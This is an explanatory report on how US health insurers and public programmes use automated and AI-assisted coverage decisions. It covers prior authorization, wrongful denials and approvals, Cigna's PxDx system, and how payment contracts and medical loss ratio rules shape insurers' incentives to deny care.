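# Cost-cutting and automated decisions in healthcare and insurance: how incentives shape which errors are tolerated

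## How coverage decisions are made and what counts as an error

Health insurers and public health programmes decide whether to pay for a treatment by checking that the patient's plan covers it and that the patient needs it. This is called a coverage decision, and it can be made before, during or after the care. The checks are collectively called utilization review. In the best-known form, prior authorization, the insurer or programme will not pay for certain drugs, scans, operations and facility stays unless the doctor gets its approval in advance.

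Payers review care because some of it is useless, or costs more than an equally good alternative. MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, reports in *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) that estimates of wasteful spending in American healthcare run from $600 billion to more than $1.9 trillion a year. Nurses, doctors and claims clerks used to do most of the reviewing, with some help from simple programs, but software now does more of it. In a 2024 survey by the association of US state insurance regulators, 37% of the large health insurers surveyed reported using AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, 2026).

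### Who pays and who decides

Traditional Medicare is the US government's own insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled, and it pays providers for each service. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports that more than half of Medicare's beneficiaries now belong instead to Medicare Advantage plans, which are private and receive a fixed amount per member to provide the same benefits. Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people with low incomes, also hands much of its work to private plans, and state agencies review the remaining requests themselves.

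An employer can insure its staff by buying a policy from an insurer, which collects the premiums and bears the risk, or by setting up a self-funded plan, in which the employer pays the claims and an insurance company only administers them. Most American workers with insurance through their job are in a self-funded plan, according to the health-policy research organisation KFF in *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). Many of them do not know it, because their insurance card carries the insurance company's name either way.

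| Payer | Whose money pays for the care | Who makes the coverage decision | Who hears an appeal outside the payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Medicare | The federal government's | Regional companies under contract to Medicare | A separate contractor, then an administrative law judge |
| Medicare Advantage plan | The plan's, out of its fixed payment per member | The plan | An independent review entity under contract to Medicare |
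| Medicaid plan | The plan's, out of a fixed payment per member from the state | The plan, under its contract with the state | The state, at a hearing |
| Insurer bearing its own risk | The insurer's, out of premiums | The insurer | An independent review organization |
| Administrator of a self-funded plan | The employer's | The administrator | An independent review organization |

### One injection, from order to appeal

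In 2019, a doctor requested a $261 steroid injection into the cervical spine for a 66-year-old member of a Medicare Advantage plan, whose neck pain from a degenerating disc had not improved with conservative treatment. The case appears in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). The inspector general drew a random sample of denials by 15 large Medicare Advantage companies and had outside experts review them.

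For a request like this one, the doctor's staff send the payer a form with the diagnosis, the procedure and the relevant notes. A clerk or a program first checks whether the plan covers the service at all, whether the doctor is in the plan's network, and whether the form is complete. A refusal on these nonmedical grounds is an administrative denial. If the request passes, the plan's clinical staff compare the notes with written criteria for the procedure. They can approve it, approve less than the doctor asked for, ask for more records, or propose a refusal.

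The federal regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Organization determinations* requires a licensed physician or other health professional with suitable expertise, including knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria, to review any refusal on medical grounds before a Medicare Advantage plan issues it. According to the Undark article *Will AI Fix Prior Authorization — or Make It Worse?*, since January 2026 most public-sector plans have had to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days.

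One plan refused to cover a neck injection because the patient was neither in a formal therapy or home exercise programme nor planning one, as its criteria required. A patient refused coverage can go without, pay out of pocket, or file an internal appeal, in which the plan reconsiders its own decision. A Medicare Advantage plan has 30 days to decide an appeal about care that has not yet happened, or 72 hours if the matter is urgent. This patient's plan reversed its refusal on appeal, as plans do in most contested cases, though patients contest few refusals.

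If the plan had upheld its denial, it would have had to forward the file to the independent review entity without the patient doing anything further. With private insurance, the patient has to request an external review. *HHS-Administered Federal External Review Process for Health Insurance Coverage*, from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, explains that an independent organization then upholds or overturns the decision. In traditional Medicare, an appeal can reach a hearing before an administrative law judge if the amount in dispute meets a minimum, which the neck injection would have just exceeded. Medicare's guide *Appeals in Original Medicare* lists the minimum as $200 for 2026.

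After approval, the doctor treats the patient and sends in a claim, and the payer makes a new coverage decision, so approval beforehand does not guarantee payment. Another plan in the HHS OIG sample refused to pay $668 for a 74-year-old's radiation therapy because its system had misread the dates the plan had authorised. The plan paid after the provider sent a screenshot of the approval. Doctors in a plan's network usually contest such refusals through a dispute procedure in the plan's provider manual, which is separate from the patient's right of appeal. For stays in a hospital or nursing facility, payers also use concurrent review, deciding during the stay whether to keep paying.

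Traditional Medicare does not require prior authorization for most services. A doctor gives an injection, for example, and bills for it, and the regional contractor pays. If anyone examines the medical record, it is often an auditor, years later. In 2026, CMS started a pilot in six states that uses AI-assisted prior authorization for selected services.

### What the software may decide

The oldest and most common programs for making coverage decisions apply fixed if-then rules to codes and dates. A rule might approve a request if the diagnosis is on a list and the patient has had fewer than four sessions this year. These programs can approve or refuse requests with no human involved. Claims systems routinely reject bills on administrative grounds, and one state told MACPAC that its system automatically refuses incomplete prior authorization requests and notifies the provider to resubmit.

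Fixed rules are easy to inspect, but a mistake in one repeats until somebody notices. In the HHS OIG sample, a programming error made one plan's system pick the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider and treat the provider as out of network on a $108 claim. The plan investigated and found 163 other payment requests that the same error might have affected. Because such systems are fast, insurers can also deny medical claims without reviewing them. The US Department of Labor accused a large administrator of denying claims in bulk with no individual judgement of medical need. According to KFF, the case ended in a settlement and a fund for the patients, so no court ruled on the accusation.

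Predictive models estimate a quantity or a probability from past cases. A typical use is to estimate how many days a patient will need in a nursing facility after a hospital stay. The estimate reflects what happened to similar patients, while coverage rules depend on this patient's current condition. CMS guidance of 2024 therefore allows Medicare Advantage plans to use a prediction as an aid but not as the sole ground for a denial. A doctor who disagrees with a prediction may find it hard to rebut because, as Mello and colleagues point out, models of this type give few clues to what drove a particular result.

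Unlike fixed rules, language models can work on free text. They can find in a doctor's notes or a faxed letter that a patient finished six weeks of physiotherapy in March, compare this with the matching line of the criteria, and draft a summary for the reviewer or a letter to the doctor. Plans can let such a tool approve requests that plainly qualify. For the rest, it assembles the file and may recommend an outcome, which a clinician then accepts or rejects. Mello and colleagues worry that a reviewer who starts from a machine's summary may form a view of the right answer before opening the record.

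Payers say that software alone does not deny care on medical grounds. Every plan that answered a 2025 industry survey agreed with a statement to that effect, and the states and plans that MACPAC interviewed said the same. These accounts are self-reported, and legal requirements vary. Medicare Advantage has an explicit rule, while Medicaid programmes that pay providers directly have no federal requirement that an expert review a denial. Oklahoma's *External medical review and clinical expertise* goes further than most states' rules, requiring the companies that run its Medicaid plans to use clinicians for medical appeals and barring them from using automated review software at all.

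Even a tool that can only approve requests or refer them to a person affects which mistakes a payer makes. A model that scores requests needs a decision threshold, the score at which the software approves a case, refuses it or sends it to a person. Suppose a model rates each request from 0 to 100 for how well it fits the criteria, and the plan automatically approves everything above 95. If the plan lowers the threshold to 80, more patients get immediate approval and nurses read fewer files, but the plan also pays for more treatments that its rules exclude. If it raises the threshold to 99, it makes fewer of those payments, but more patients who qualify must wait for a human reviewer, who may get the case wrong.

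### Wrongful denials and wrongful approvals

A denial is wrongful when the request meets the coverage rules. The denial of the neck injection was one example. HHS OIG's physicians judged the injection medically necessary, given the patient's test results and failed earlier treatment, and its coding expert found no national or local Medicare rule that required an exercise programme for coverage. Other wrongful denials in the sample came from misreading. One plan denied injections in three sections of a patient's spine because it said Medicare capped the number per section, but the local rule it cited contained no such cap.

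A wrongful approval is payment for care that does not meet the coverage rules. HHS OIG's *Medicare Improperly Paid Physicians for Epidural Steroid Injection Sessions* covers 2019 and 2020, when traditional Medicare paid doctors $52.8 million for about 303,000 sessions of steroid injections near the spinal nerves. Of that, $3.6 million paid for sessions beyond the number local rules allowed. Only ten of Medicare's 12 contractor regions had a limit at the time, so payment for an extra session could be improper in one region and proper in another. All 12 have since adopted revised limits of up to four sessions in 12 months.

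Both definitions measure a decision against the rules, not the patient's health, so a plan can correctly refuse a treatment that would have helped, and Medicare can wrongly pay for one that did. HHS OIG's *Medicare Improperly Paid Physicians an Estimated $30 Million for Spinal Facet-Joint Interventions* found that 66 of 120 sampled sessions broke at least one Medicare requirement, but the auditors checked the records only against billing requirements and did not ask whether the patients needed the procedure. Some of those 66 sessions may have been appropriate care with faulty paperwork.

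### Delay and missing documents

An insurer can reach the right decision and still fail the patient by taking too long. An 81-year-old with cancer of the womb lining needed a CT scan to see how far it had spread. Her plan refused, her doctor appealed with more information, and the plan approved the scan five weeks after the original request. The final decision was right, but no later payment could restore the lost time. Delay can also have the same effect as a denial, because some patients give up on a treatment while they wait, and a payer's denial statistics don't include them.

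When a payer refuses a request because a document is missing, the decision may be correct for the file it received. If a doctor's office forgets to attach the notes showing that physiotherapy failed, the reviewer cannot know that the patient qualifies. The refusal then follows the rules even though the patient meets them, and the office can fix the problem by sending the notes. The refusal is the payer's error when the payer already has what it needs. One plan refused an 82-year-old a $3,674 Botox injection for incontinence for lack of records on earlier use of the drug, although those records had come with the request. Another asked for more documentation before a lower back injection, then refused it, although HHS OIG's physicians found the existing notes sufficient. A refusal for "insufficient documentation" may or may not be a payer error, so anyone counting errors has to decide how to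 classify such cases.

### When "medically necessary" has no agreed answer

The definitions above assume that someone can tell whether a request met the rules. This is easy for a limit of four sessions a year, but most refusals on clinical grounds depend on whether the care was medically necessary. Payers define medical necessity differently even for the same treatment, such as epidural steroid injections. UnitedHealthcare requires radiating nerve pain that has not responded to at least four weeks of conservative treatment. Capital Blue Cross' *Epidural Steroid Injections for Back Pain* also requires four weeks, but allows up to six injections in 12 months where Medicare allows four sessions. Excellus BlueCross BlueShield's *Epidural Steroid Injections* also generally requires a recent MRI or CT scan for injections in the neck. A 2023 draft policy for a Medicaid plan, published by the Louisiana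 Department of Health, requires six weeks of active treatment within the past six months.

A patient with five weeks of treatment and no scan has waited long enough to satisfy UnitedHealthcare, is a week short of the Louisiana plan's requirement, and lacks a document that Excellus requires. It is hard to see what fact about the patient's neck would make one of these insurers right and the others wrong.

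A Medicare Advantage plan's coverage criteria may be "no more restrictive" than those of traditional Medicare, but it was unclear when plans could add their own criteria. One plan refused a chest CT scan to a 64-year-old with a pacemaker, chest pain and shortness of breath because the patient had not had an x-ray first. Under Medicare's national rule, there is no general requirement for other tests before a CT scan, and HHS OIG's physicians thought the scan was needed to rule out an aneurysm. But CMS officials told HHS OIG that plans could add criteria that were based on evidence and did not contradict Medicare's. HHS OIG could not tell whether CMS would have allowed the refusal, so it asked for clearer guidance, which CMS agreed to provide.

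Expert review reduces the disagreement but does not remove it. In the HHS OIG study, a physician first read each file that raised a medical question. If that physician thought the service was necessary, or wanted a second opinion, a panel of three discussed the case until they agreed. Files that the first reader confidently judged unnecessary went no further, so the panel was better able to reject a suspected wrongful denial than to find one the first reader had missed. HHS OIG cautioned that the results depended on its reviewers' clinical judgement and on the records the plans supplied.

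The same difficulty affects software. To train or test a model, a developer needs past requests labeled with the right answer, and the cheapest source is the insurer's own record of approvals and refusals. Where the criteria are clear, a careful reviewer could find and correct the mistakes in that record. In disputed cases, the record shows only one payer's habits, and a model trained on it will score well for repeating them.

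## What automation saves: staff time and medical spending

An insurer that automates its coverage decisions can save money by spending less on the staff who review requests and claims, and by refusing more of them and so paying for less care. Averted spending is the money a payer would have paid for a service if it had not refused the request or claim.

Companies often announce savings in staff time and medical spending as a single figure, under a word such as "productivity", but the two affect patients quite differently. Patients lose nothing when a health plan reads faxes faster. When a plan spends less on care, it may have avoided paying for an unnecessary scan, or for a necessary one that the patient then paid for or went without.

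### What it costs to handle a request

The non-profit CAQH surveys American insurers and providers about their paperwork every year. CAQH (2025) estimates that a medical provider spends an average of $8.03 on an administrative transaction done by hand and $2.65 on an electronic one. These averages cover all routine transactions between providers and insurers, from checking that a patient is insured to asking about a late payment. Prior authorization lags behind most of the others. Only 40% of prior authorizations are fully electronic, up from 31% two years earlier, compared with 98% of claim submissions.

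A health plan's costs are even lower. An earlier edition of the CAQH index put them at about $3.50 for a prior authorization handled by hand and about five cents for a fully electronic one. At $50 an hour, $3.50 buys roughly four minutes of a nurse's time, so the figure must mostly cover receiving the request and sending an answer, with very little clinical reading. Few public figures exist for the cost of the harder work, comparing the notes with the criteria, which nurses and doctors do and language models have begun to take over.

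Doctors' offices do most of the work of prior authorization. *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (Rediger, 2026) cites an American Medical Association survey in which a typical practice completed 39 to 45 prior authorizations per physician each week and spent about 13 staff hours on them, or 17 to 20 minutes each. These figures are doctors' own estimates, and the association campaigns against prior authorization. CAQH (2026) calculates that sending a request electronically instead of by fax, email or mail saves the provider 15 minutes. Even so, it expects electronic prior authorization to save only another $461 million a year, out of $21 billion still available from automating all medical and dental transactions.

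These sums are small next to the price of care. The plan that refused the $261 neck injection might have saved a few dollars in handling if a computer had approved it immediately. The refusal would have saved the plan $261 if the patient had not appealed.

### What insurers report saving

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, plans to invest $3 billion in AI over 2026 and 2027. Its executives expect a return of two dollars for every dollar spent (Miami Herald, *UnitedHealth's $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors*, 2026), much of it within 12 to 18 months (Becker's Payer Issues, *UnitedHealth is spending $1.5B on AI this year*). On a call in January 2026, Timothy Noel, who runs the insurance division, forecast that operating costs would fall by nearly $1 billion that year (Sanjay, *UnitedHealth Bets Big On AI, Targets $1 Billion In Cost Savings*, 2026). By July, every claim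 and prior authorization at the company ran through AI, according to PYMNTS (*UnitedHealth Says AI Now Runs Every Function of Its Business*, 2026).

Operating costs are what the company spends on running itself, excluding payments to doctors and hospitals, so Noel's billion is a saving on office work. This fits with the account Sandeep Dadlani, the head of UnitedHealth's data and technology division, gave reporters. He said that almost 99% of the company's AI applications are administrative and that it uses AI to approve care but never to deny it. He also said the company saw no direct link between AI and job cuts, which makes it harder to tell which costs are falling.

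UnitedHealth reported about $264 billion in medical costs for 2024, so a 0.4% fall would match the whole $1 billion operating saving. If the new tools changed the refusal rate even slightly, the effect on medical costs could exceed the savings in staff time, and a forecast of operating costs would not include it.

Cigna, another large insurer, announced a $3 billion productivity programme in September 2026. *Cigna unveils $3B productivity initiative, including use of AI* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) lists automation, tougher management of suppliers and more efficient employees among the programme's aims. The $3 billion is therefore not a measure of savings from AI, let alone from AI in coverage decisions. Cigna separately aims to save $200 million by using AI to follow patients with chronic illnesses more closely, according to BFM Bourse's *Cigna veut économiser 200 millions de dollars grâce à l'intelligence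 artificielle*. If that works, much of the saving should come from lower medical spending without any refusals of coverage, since patients who stay well need less treatment.

All of these figures are the companies' own, several are forecasts, and the companies want to convince investors. Michelle Mello, the Stanford law and health policy professor who led the work on insurers' AI cited earlier, complains in Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) that insurers have not shared the data that would show whether AI benefits their members.

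### How many insurers use AI

The most often quoted adoption figure is that 84% of large health insurers use AI. It comes from the 2024 survey of 93 insurers in 16 states by the state regulators' association (NAIC). Humphreys (2025) summarises the results for the association in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*. The share rises to 92% if it includes companies that were planning or exploring AI. The seven companies with no plans most often said they saw no compelling business reason to use it.

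The 84% is much higher than the 37% for prior authorization because it covers any use of AI in the business, including marketing and fraud detection. The regulators also defined AI broadly, to include generalized linear models, a family of statistical formulas that insurers have used for decades. They asked only about policies on which the insurer bears the risk, mainly those sold to individuals and employers, along with student plans. The survey therefore left out self-funded plans, which cover most insured workers.

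The answers on prior authorization partly support the insurers' claim that they use AI mainly to approve requests. Of the 76 companies selling individual policies, 52 listed approving requests as a use of AI, but nine listed denying them. These counts must include companies that were only planning or exploring such uses, because only about 34 insurers (37% of 93) were already using AI for prior authorization.

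Insurers vary in how closely they check their models. NAIC announced that nearly 92% of those surveyed had principles for governing AI. But when Humphreys and his colleagues asked about specific practices, 25 of 84 companies said they did not audit their models, and 15 said they did not document the accuracy of their results. A company without these checks can report how much staff time a tool saves without knowing how much of the savings on care came from mistakes.

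### Why cheaper review leads to more review

Mello and colleagues report a fear that AI could "supercharge a flawed process" by making prior authorization cheaper to run. The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a review costs the payer k dollars, the service costs V dollars, and a share f of reviews end in a denial that stands. On average a review averts f × V dollars of spending, so it pays for itself when

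k < f × V, or equivalently V > k ÷ f.

If the denial rate f is, for illustration, 5%, a $50 review is worthwhile only for services above $1,000, while a $1 review is worthwhile for anything above $20. A 5% rate is realistic because Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy, and reversed some of their denials on appeal.

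| Share of reviews ending in a denial that stands | Break-even price at $50 a review | Break-even price at $5 a review | Break-even price at $1 a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5,000 | $500 | $100 |
| 5% | $1,000 | $100 | $20 |
| 20% | $250 | $25 | $5 |

Suppose a plan receives 1,000 requests a month, of which 100 are for services costing $5,000, 300 for services costing $500 and 600 for services costing $60. If f is 5% and a review costs $50, the plan reviews only the 100 most expensive requests. It spends $5,000 on reviews, denies five requests and averts $25,000 of spending. If a review costs $1, it pays to review all 1,000. The plan then spends $1,000 on reviews, denies 50 requests and averts $34,300 of spending.

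The plan saves $13,300 a month, $4,000 on reviews and $9,300 on care it no longer pays for. It also denies coverage to ten times as many patients. If one denial in ten is wrongful, wrongful denials rise from one every two months to five a month, even though the software is just as accurate as the nurses were.

A tool that can only approve requests has a similar effect. Suppose software screens every request for $1 and sends the doubtful tenth to nurses, who review them at $50 each and refuse half. The average review then costs $6 and f is still 5%, so review saves money on any service that costs more than $120. The plan can now profitably review services it used to approve without review, even though the software never denies a request.

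The formula includes only the payer's costs and savings. If each request costs the doctor's office $10 in staff time, reviewing a $100 service costs the payer and provider $11 combined and averts $5 in medical spending. The payer still comes out ahead because it pays only $1 of the review cost. The formula also gives the same result for refusing a necessary scan as for refusing a useless one, since both raise f unless the patient appeals and wins.

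Insurers sometimes cut back on prior authorization. By the end of 2026, UnitedHealthcare is removing it from 30% of the services that required it, including some outpatient surgery, echocardiograms and chiropractic care, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *UnitedHealth Group in the headlines*. This is partly consistent with the formula, because when a plan approves nearly every request, f is close to zero and review saves little, however cheap it is. But insurers are also under pressure from Washington and an angry public. Dozens of them signed a pledge in June 2025 to ease prior authorization, and a year later some said they would not carry out every part of it, according to KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (2026). Traditional Medicare, by contrast, is adding review through its six-state pilot, WISeR.

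### Cigna's PxDx system

The best-documented example of very cheap review, a Cigna system called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), predates the current wave of AI. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong described it in March 2023 in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an article for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum that drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

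PxDx processed claims for care patients had already received. Cigna kept a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which it considered each one acceptable. Software checked the procedure and diagnosis codes on each claim against this list. Cigna paid the claim if the codes matched, and otherwise the claim went to a company doctor to deny on medical grounds. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

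According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes a claim. Even at $200 an hour, 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time costs less than seven cents, so almost any claim on the list was worth checking.

The reporters also found an estimate Cigna made in 2014, when it was considering adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list. Cigna expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal. In the illustrative case above, a $50 manual review would not be worth its cost for a $135 service. With PxDx, the saving was almost entirely in medical spending, since Cigna had been paying these claims without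 reviewing them.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It described PxDx as a way to check the codes on common, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster. The company also said the review took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. That last point is fair, but a refused claim can still leave the patient with a bill. One patient in the article, himself a doctor, owed $350 for a vitamin D test.

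The article shows how fast the doctors worked and gives good grounds for doubting that they used clinical judgement, but it doesn't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Some claims presumably carried a mistaken code, and others were for tests that Cigna's policy excluded. Checking would require the patients' files, which the doctors did not open, according to the former employees. Rediger notes a class action that alleges the same number of denials and the same 1.2 seconds, but a similar newspaper report does not oblige a court to accept those allegations.

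### The case for reviewing care

Doctors order some care that does little good, and a payer that never checks will pay for it. In *Measuring Low-Value Care in Medicare* (2014), Aaron Schwartz, Bruce Landon and colleagues searched the 2009 claims of people in traditional Medicare for 26 services that usually bring little or no benefit, such as scans for uncomplicated back pain. Under a narrow definition, designed to avoid counting appropriate care, a quarter of beneficiaries had received at least one such service that year, at a cost of $1.9 billion, or 0.6% of spending. Under a broader definition, 42% had received one, at a cost of $8.5 billion.

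The gap between those two results shows how hard it is to find wasteful care from billing codes. The narrow definition misses some useless scans, and the broad one includes some that patients needed. PxDx relied on the same kind of data, but its mistakes affected people's claims.

William Shrank, Teresa Rogstad and Natasha Parekh (2019), in *Waste in the US Health Care System*, estimated that overtreatment and low-value care cost the country between $76 billion and $101 billion a year, and administrative complexity $266 billion. Reviewers therefore have a lot of low-value care to find, but reviewing adds to administrative waste, which is already larger.

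The strongest evidence that review can be worth its cost comes from Medicare's drug benefit, which private plans run. In *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, Zarek Brot-Goldberg, Samantha Burn, Timothy Layton and Boris Vabson (2023) studied people with low incomes, whom Medicare assigns at random to a default plan if they do not choose one. Because plans require prior authorization for different drugs, two similar people who take the same drug may face different rules by chance, so the economists could attribute differences in their prescriptions to the rules. People can leave their assigned plan, but many stay, enough for the comparison to work.

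When a plan required authorization for a drug, its use fell by 26.8%. About half of the people who stopped or never started took a related drug instead, and the other half took nothing. Across all drugs, the restrictions reduced drug spending by $96 per person per year, or 3.6%, and created about $10 in paperwork costs. The economists counted costs to doctors' offices as well as to plans, so this is a much stricter test than the payer's own break-even formula.

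Part of that saving probably came from requests that nobody filed. A doctor who knows that one drug requires a form may prescribe another that doesn't. The break-even formula leaves out these cases because f covers only denials, so it understates what a requirement saves the payer. If another ten patients never apply for every 100 reviews, the service price at which a $50 review breaks even falls from $1,000 to $333.

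The study is limited as a defense of AI review because it measures spending and prescriptions, not whether the patients who took no drug needed one. The saving may have done little harm to the half who switched, but its effect on the others is unknown. The patients also had low incomes, which may make it harder for them to contest a refusal or pay for the drug themselves. The results may not apply to operations or nursing-home stays, which often have no close substitute.

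The study also looked at review done by people, using forms, faxes and phone calls, so automation could change the result in either direction. Software should reduce the $10 spent on paperwork. But if doctors' software also fills in the forms, the paperwork will deter fewer weak requests, and some of the $96 in savings may disappear. Plans had good reason to start with the drugs on which review saved most, so extending it to cheaper drugs should avert less spending per request. The average return of nearly ten dollars for each dollar of paperwork is therefore a poor guide to what a plan would gain from reviewing one more drug.

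## How payment contracts price a wrong decision

The break-even calculation for review counted every denial that stands as a saving, whether or not the patient qualified for the treatment. A second calculation gives the payer's expected gain from a wrongful denial:

s × V × (1 − a × r) − a × h − D

V is again the price of the service, and s is the share of that price the payer keeps when it does not pay. The appeal rate, a, is the share of refusals that patients or doctors challenge, and the overturn rate, r, is the share of those challenges that succeed. The payer therefore ends up paying in a × r of refusals and keeps its saving in the rest. Each appeal costs it h in staff time and fees. D is every other cost of being wrong, such as fines, members who leave, and later illness the payer has to cover.

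### What a payer gains by refusing a valid request

Suppose a payer that keeps the whole saving (s = 1) wrongly denies 100 requests for a $1,000 service. Ten patients appeal and eight win, so the payer avoids $92,000 of spending. If each appeal costs $100 to handle, the payer is left with $91,000, or $910 per denial, before accounting for D.

These numbers are illustrative, but the payer can still gain when more appeals succeed. If all ten appeals succeeded, the gain would be $890. If all 100 patients appealed and 80 won, the payer would still gain $100 per patient. A 10% appeal rate is also high for some kinds of insurance. Horný and Hoagland (2026) report in *Health Insurance Claim Denials* that people with individual policies appeal fewer than 1% of denied claims.

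If the patients did not qualify and only one appeal in ten succeeded, the payer would gain $980 per denial. Before counting D, a mistaken denial is therefore worth only $70 less to the payer than a correct one.

Whether the refusal was right affects the result only through r and D. Suppose an insurer buys a more accurate model and learns that some of the patients it has been refusing do qualify. Approving each one costs the insurer $910 it would otherwise have kept, so it has no financial reason to approve them unless D is larger than that. The model may also identify patients the insurer has been wrongly approving, and refusing them saves nearly the full price of the service. An insurer that judged the model purely by its financial return would correct the wrongful approvals but not the wrongful denials.

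Automation also lowers h. Horný and Hoagland point out that software has made it much cheaper to deny claims that appeals later reverse. Cutting h from $100 to $10 hardly matters for a $1,000 service, where it raises the payer's gain on each wrongful denial from $910 to $919. For a $10 service, the same cut turns an 80-cent loss into an $8.20 gain.

The payer's contract with whoever supplies the money fixes s and determines much of D. With the same $1,000 service and the same appeals, the contracts compare like this:

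| Contract | Share of the saving the payer keeps (s) | Gain per wrongful denial, before D | What D mainly consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage plan above its minimum medical loss ratio | 1 | $910 | Later illness, lost quality bonuses, sanctions |
| Insurer bearing its own risk, above its minimum | 1 | $910 | Customers who leave, later illness |
| The same insurer, below its minimum | 0 | −$10 | The same |
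| Administrator of a self-funded plan, flat fee | 0 | −$10 | An employer that takes its business elsewhere |
| The same administrator, keeping 30% of savings | 0.3 | $266 | The same, and lawsuits |
| Medicare's claims contractor, reimbursed for its costs | 0 | $0 | Poor performance reviews, a lost contract |

### A fixed payment per member

Medicare pays a Medicare Advantage plan by capitation, an amount for each member that varies with the illnesses the plan has recorded for that member. The payment does not fall when the plan refuses a treatment, so the plan keeps the full price of that treatment.

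Capitation also makes the plan pay for the member's later care. Suppose that refusing a $1,000 treatment raises the member's risk of a $20,000 hospital stay by five percentage points. The expected hospital bill is $1,000, which is more than the $910 gain from refusing, so the plan loses money. But if there is a 50% chance that the member will have changed plans or died before the illness appears, the expected bill falls to $500 and refusing is profitable again. A capitated plan therefore has a much stronger financial reason to cover care that prevents a fall next week than care that prevents liver disease in ten years.

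A lawsuit against UnitedHealth includes an example of a coverage denial that was soon followed by new costs. Ziegler's *AI-Generated Denials* recounts the allegations of Carol Clemens, who entered a nursing facility after a life-threatening collapse. Ten days later, her plan told her it would stop paying. Her doctor had prescribed at least three more weeks, but she lost her appeal and went home on January 3, 2024. Three days later she fell and had a severe brain bleed, which put her in the hospital for over two weeks and then back in the nursing facility.

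If the allegations are accurate, the plan avoided paying for about two weeks of nursing care, and a much more expensive hospital stay followed. D includes only the part of the hospital cost that the plan paid. Clemens says she owed more than $16,000 for care the plan would not cover, and that money is not a cost to the plan.

### Insurers near their minimum medical loss ratio

US law limits how much of its premiums an insurer can keep. eCFR's *Formula for calculating an issuer's medical loss ratio* defines this ratio as an insurer's spending on claims and quality improvement divided by its premiums after taxes and fees. The minimum is 80% for policies sold to individuals and small employers, and 85% for large employers and Medicare Advantage. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference. In an example from the regulation on FindLaw, an insurer with a ratio of 75% against a minimum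 of 80% must return 5% of its premiums.

*Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) shows how the rule can remove the reward for cutting care. In its hypothetical example, an insurer that collects $100 in premiums and pays $79 in claims must refund $1. If it refuses another dollar's worth of care, it must refund $2, and it has also paid for the review. For this insurer s is zero, and a wrongful denial costs it $10 in appeals plus D. If it had paid $85 in claims instead, it would have kept every dollar it refused until claims fell to $80.

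Insurers calculate the ratio for all their business in one state and market over a year, so in March an insurer may not know whether it will finish above or below the minimum. If it thinks the odds are even, s is about 0.5 and the expected gain from a wrongful denial is $450.

The economists tested the idea on insurers' financial reports from 2005 to 2013. They compared insurers that had usually been below the minimum before the rule took effect in 2011 with those already meeting it. The insurers that had been below it raised their medical spending almost exactly enough to close the gap. Claims rose by 7% in the individual market and by 2% in the employer market, though the second estimate is imprecise. Premiums did not fall. This is good evidence that medical spending responds to the rule, but it is indirect evidence about denials. An insurer can spend more on claims by refusing fewer of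 them, bargaining less hard over prices or selling more generous policies, and the financial reports do not separate these.

Horný and Hoagland argue that insurers' interest in controlling their loss ratios may lead them to deny doubtful claims they would otherwise pay. This can be true even though a minimum loss ratio weakens the incentive to deny claims, because insurers lose the saving from a denial only when they are below the minimum. An insurer comfortably above it still keeps the whole saving. By 2013, insurers that met the minimum covered about 70% of people in the individual market, up from 48% in 2010.

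The rule also caps profit as a percentage of premiums but not in dollars. An insurer that spends $80 of a $100 premium on care has $20 left for overheads and profit. If care cost $160 and customers accepted a $200 premium, it would have $40. Over several years, an insurer near the minimum may therefore have little reason to keep medical costs down, provided that its competitors' costs rise too.

Medicare Advantage plans face harsher penalties for falling short. According to AIR's *Medicare Advantage Fraud, Waste, and Abuse Policy Options* (2026), CMS can stop a plan from enrolling new members if it misses the 85% rule three years running, and can end the contract after five. The Center for American Progress counts eight plans that have lost the right to enrol new members since 2020, four of them UnitedHealthcare's. For a plan in its third straight year below 85%, each further refusal saves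 nothing and makes a ban more likely.

### Payments to companies the insurer owns

Large insurers increasingly own clinics, pharmacies and home-care companies, which gives them a way around the minimum. If the insurer with $79 in claims pays its own clinics $1 more for the same visits, its ratio reaches 80%, it owes no refund, and the parent company keeps the dollar as clinic profit. Brookings' *Related businesses and preservation of Medicare's Medical Loss Ratio rules* describes this as a way for Medicare Advantage companies to weaken the rule. An insurer that sends enough of its spending through its own companies can bring s back towards 1 for the group as a whole.

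Insurers pay related businesses enough to make this possible. In 2019, UnitedHealthcare sent 17% of its Medicare Advantage spending to related businesses, more than double its 2016 share, and CVS/Aetna sent about 13%. Optum Health, the part of UnitedHealth that runs clinics and employs doctors, took in $100.5 billion in 2025, of which related companies paid $63.6 billion, according to Brookings' *Mapping vertical integration in US health insurance*.

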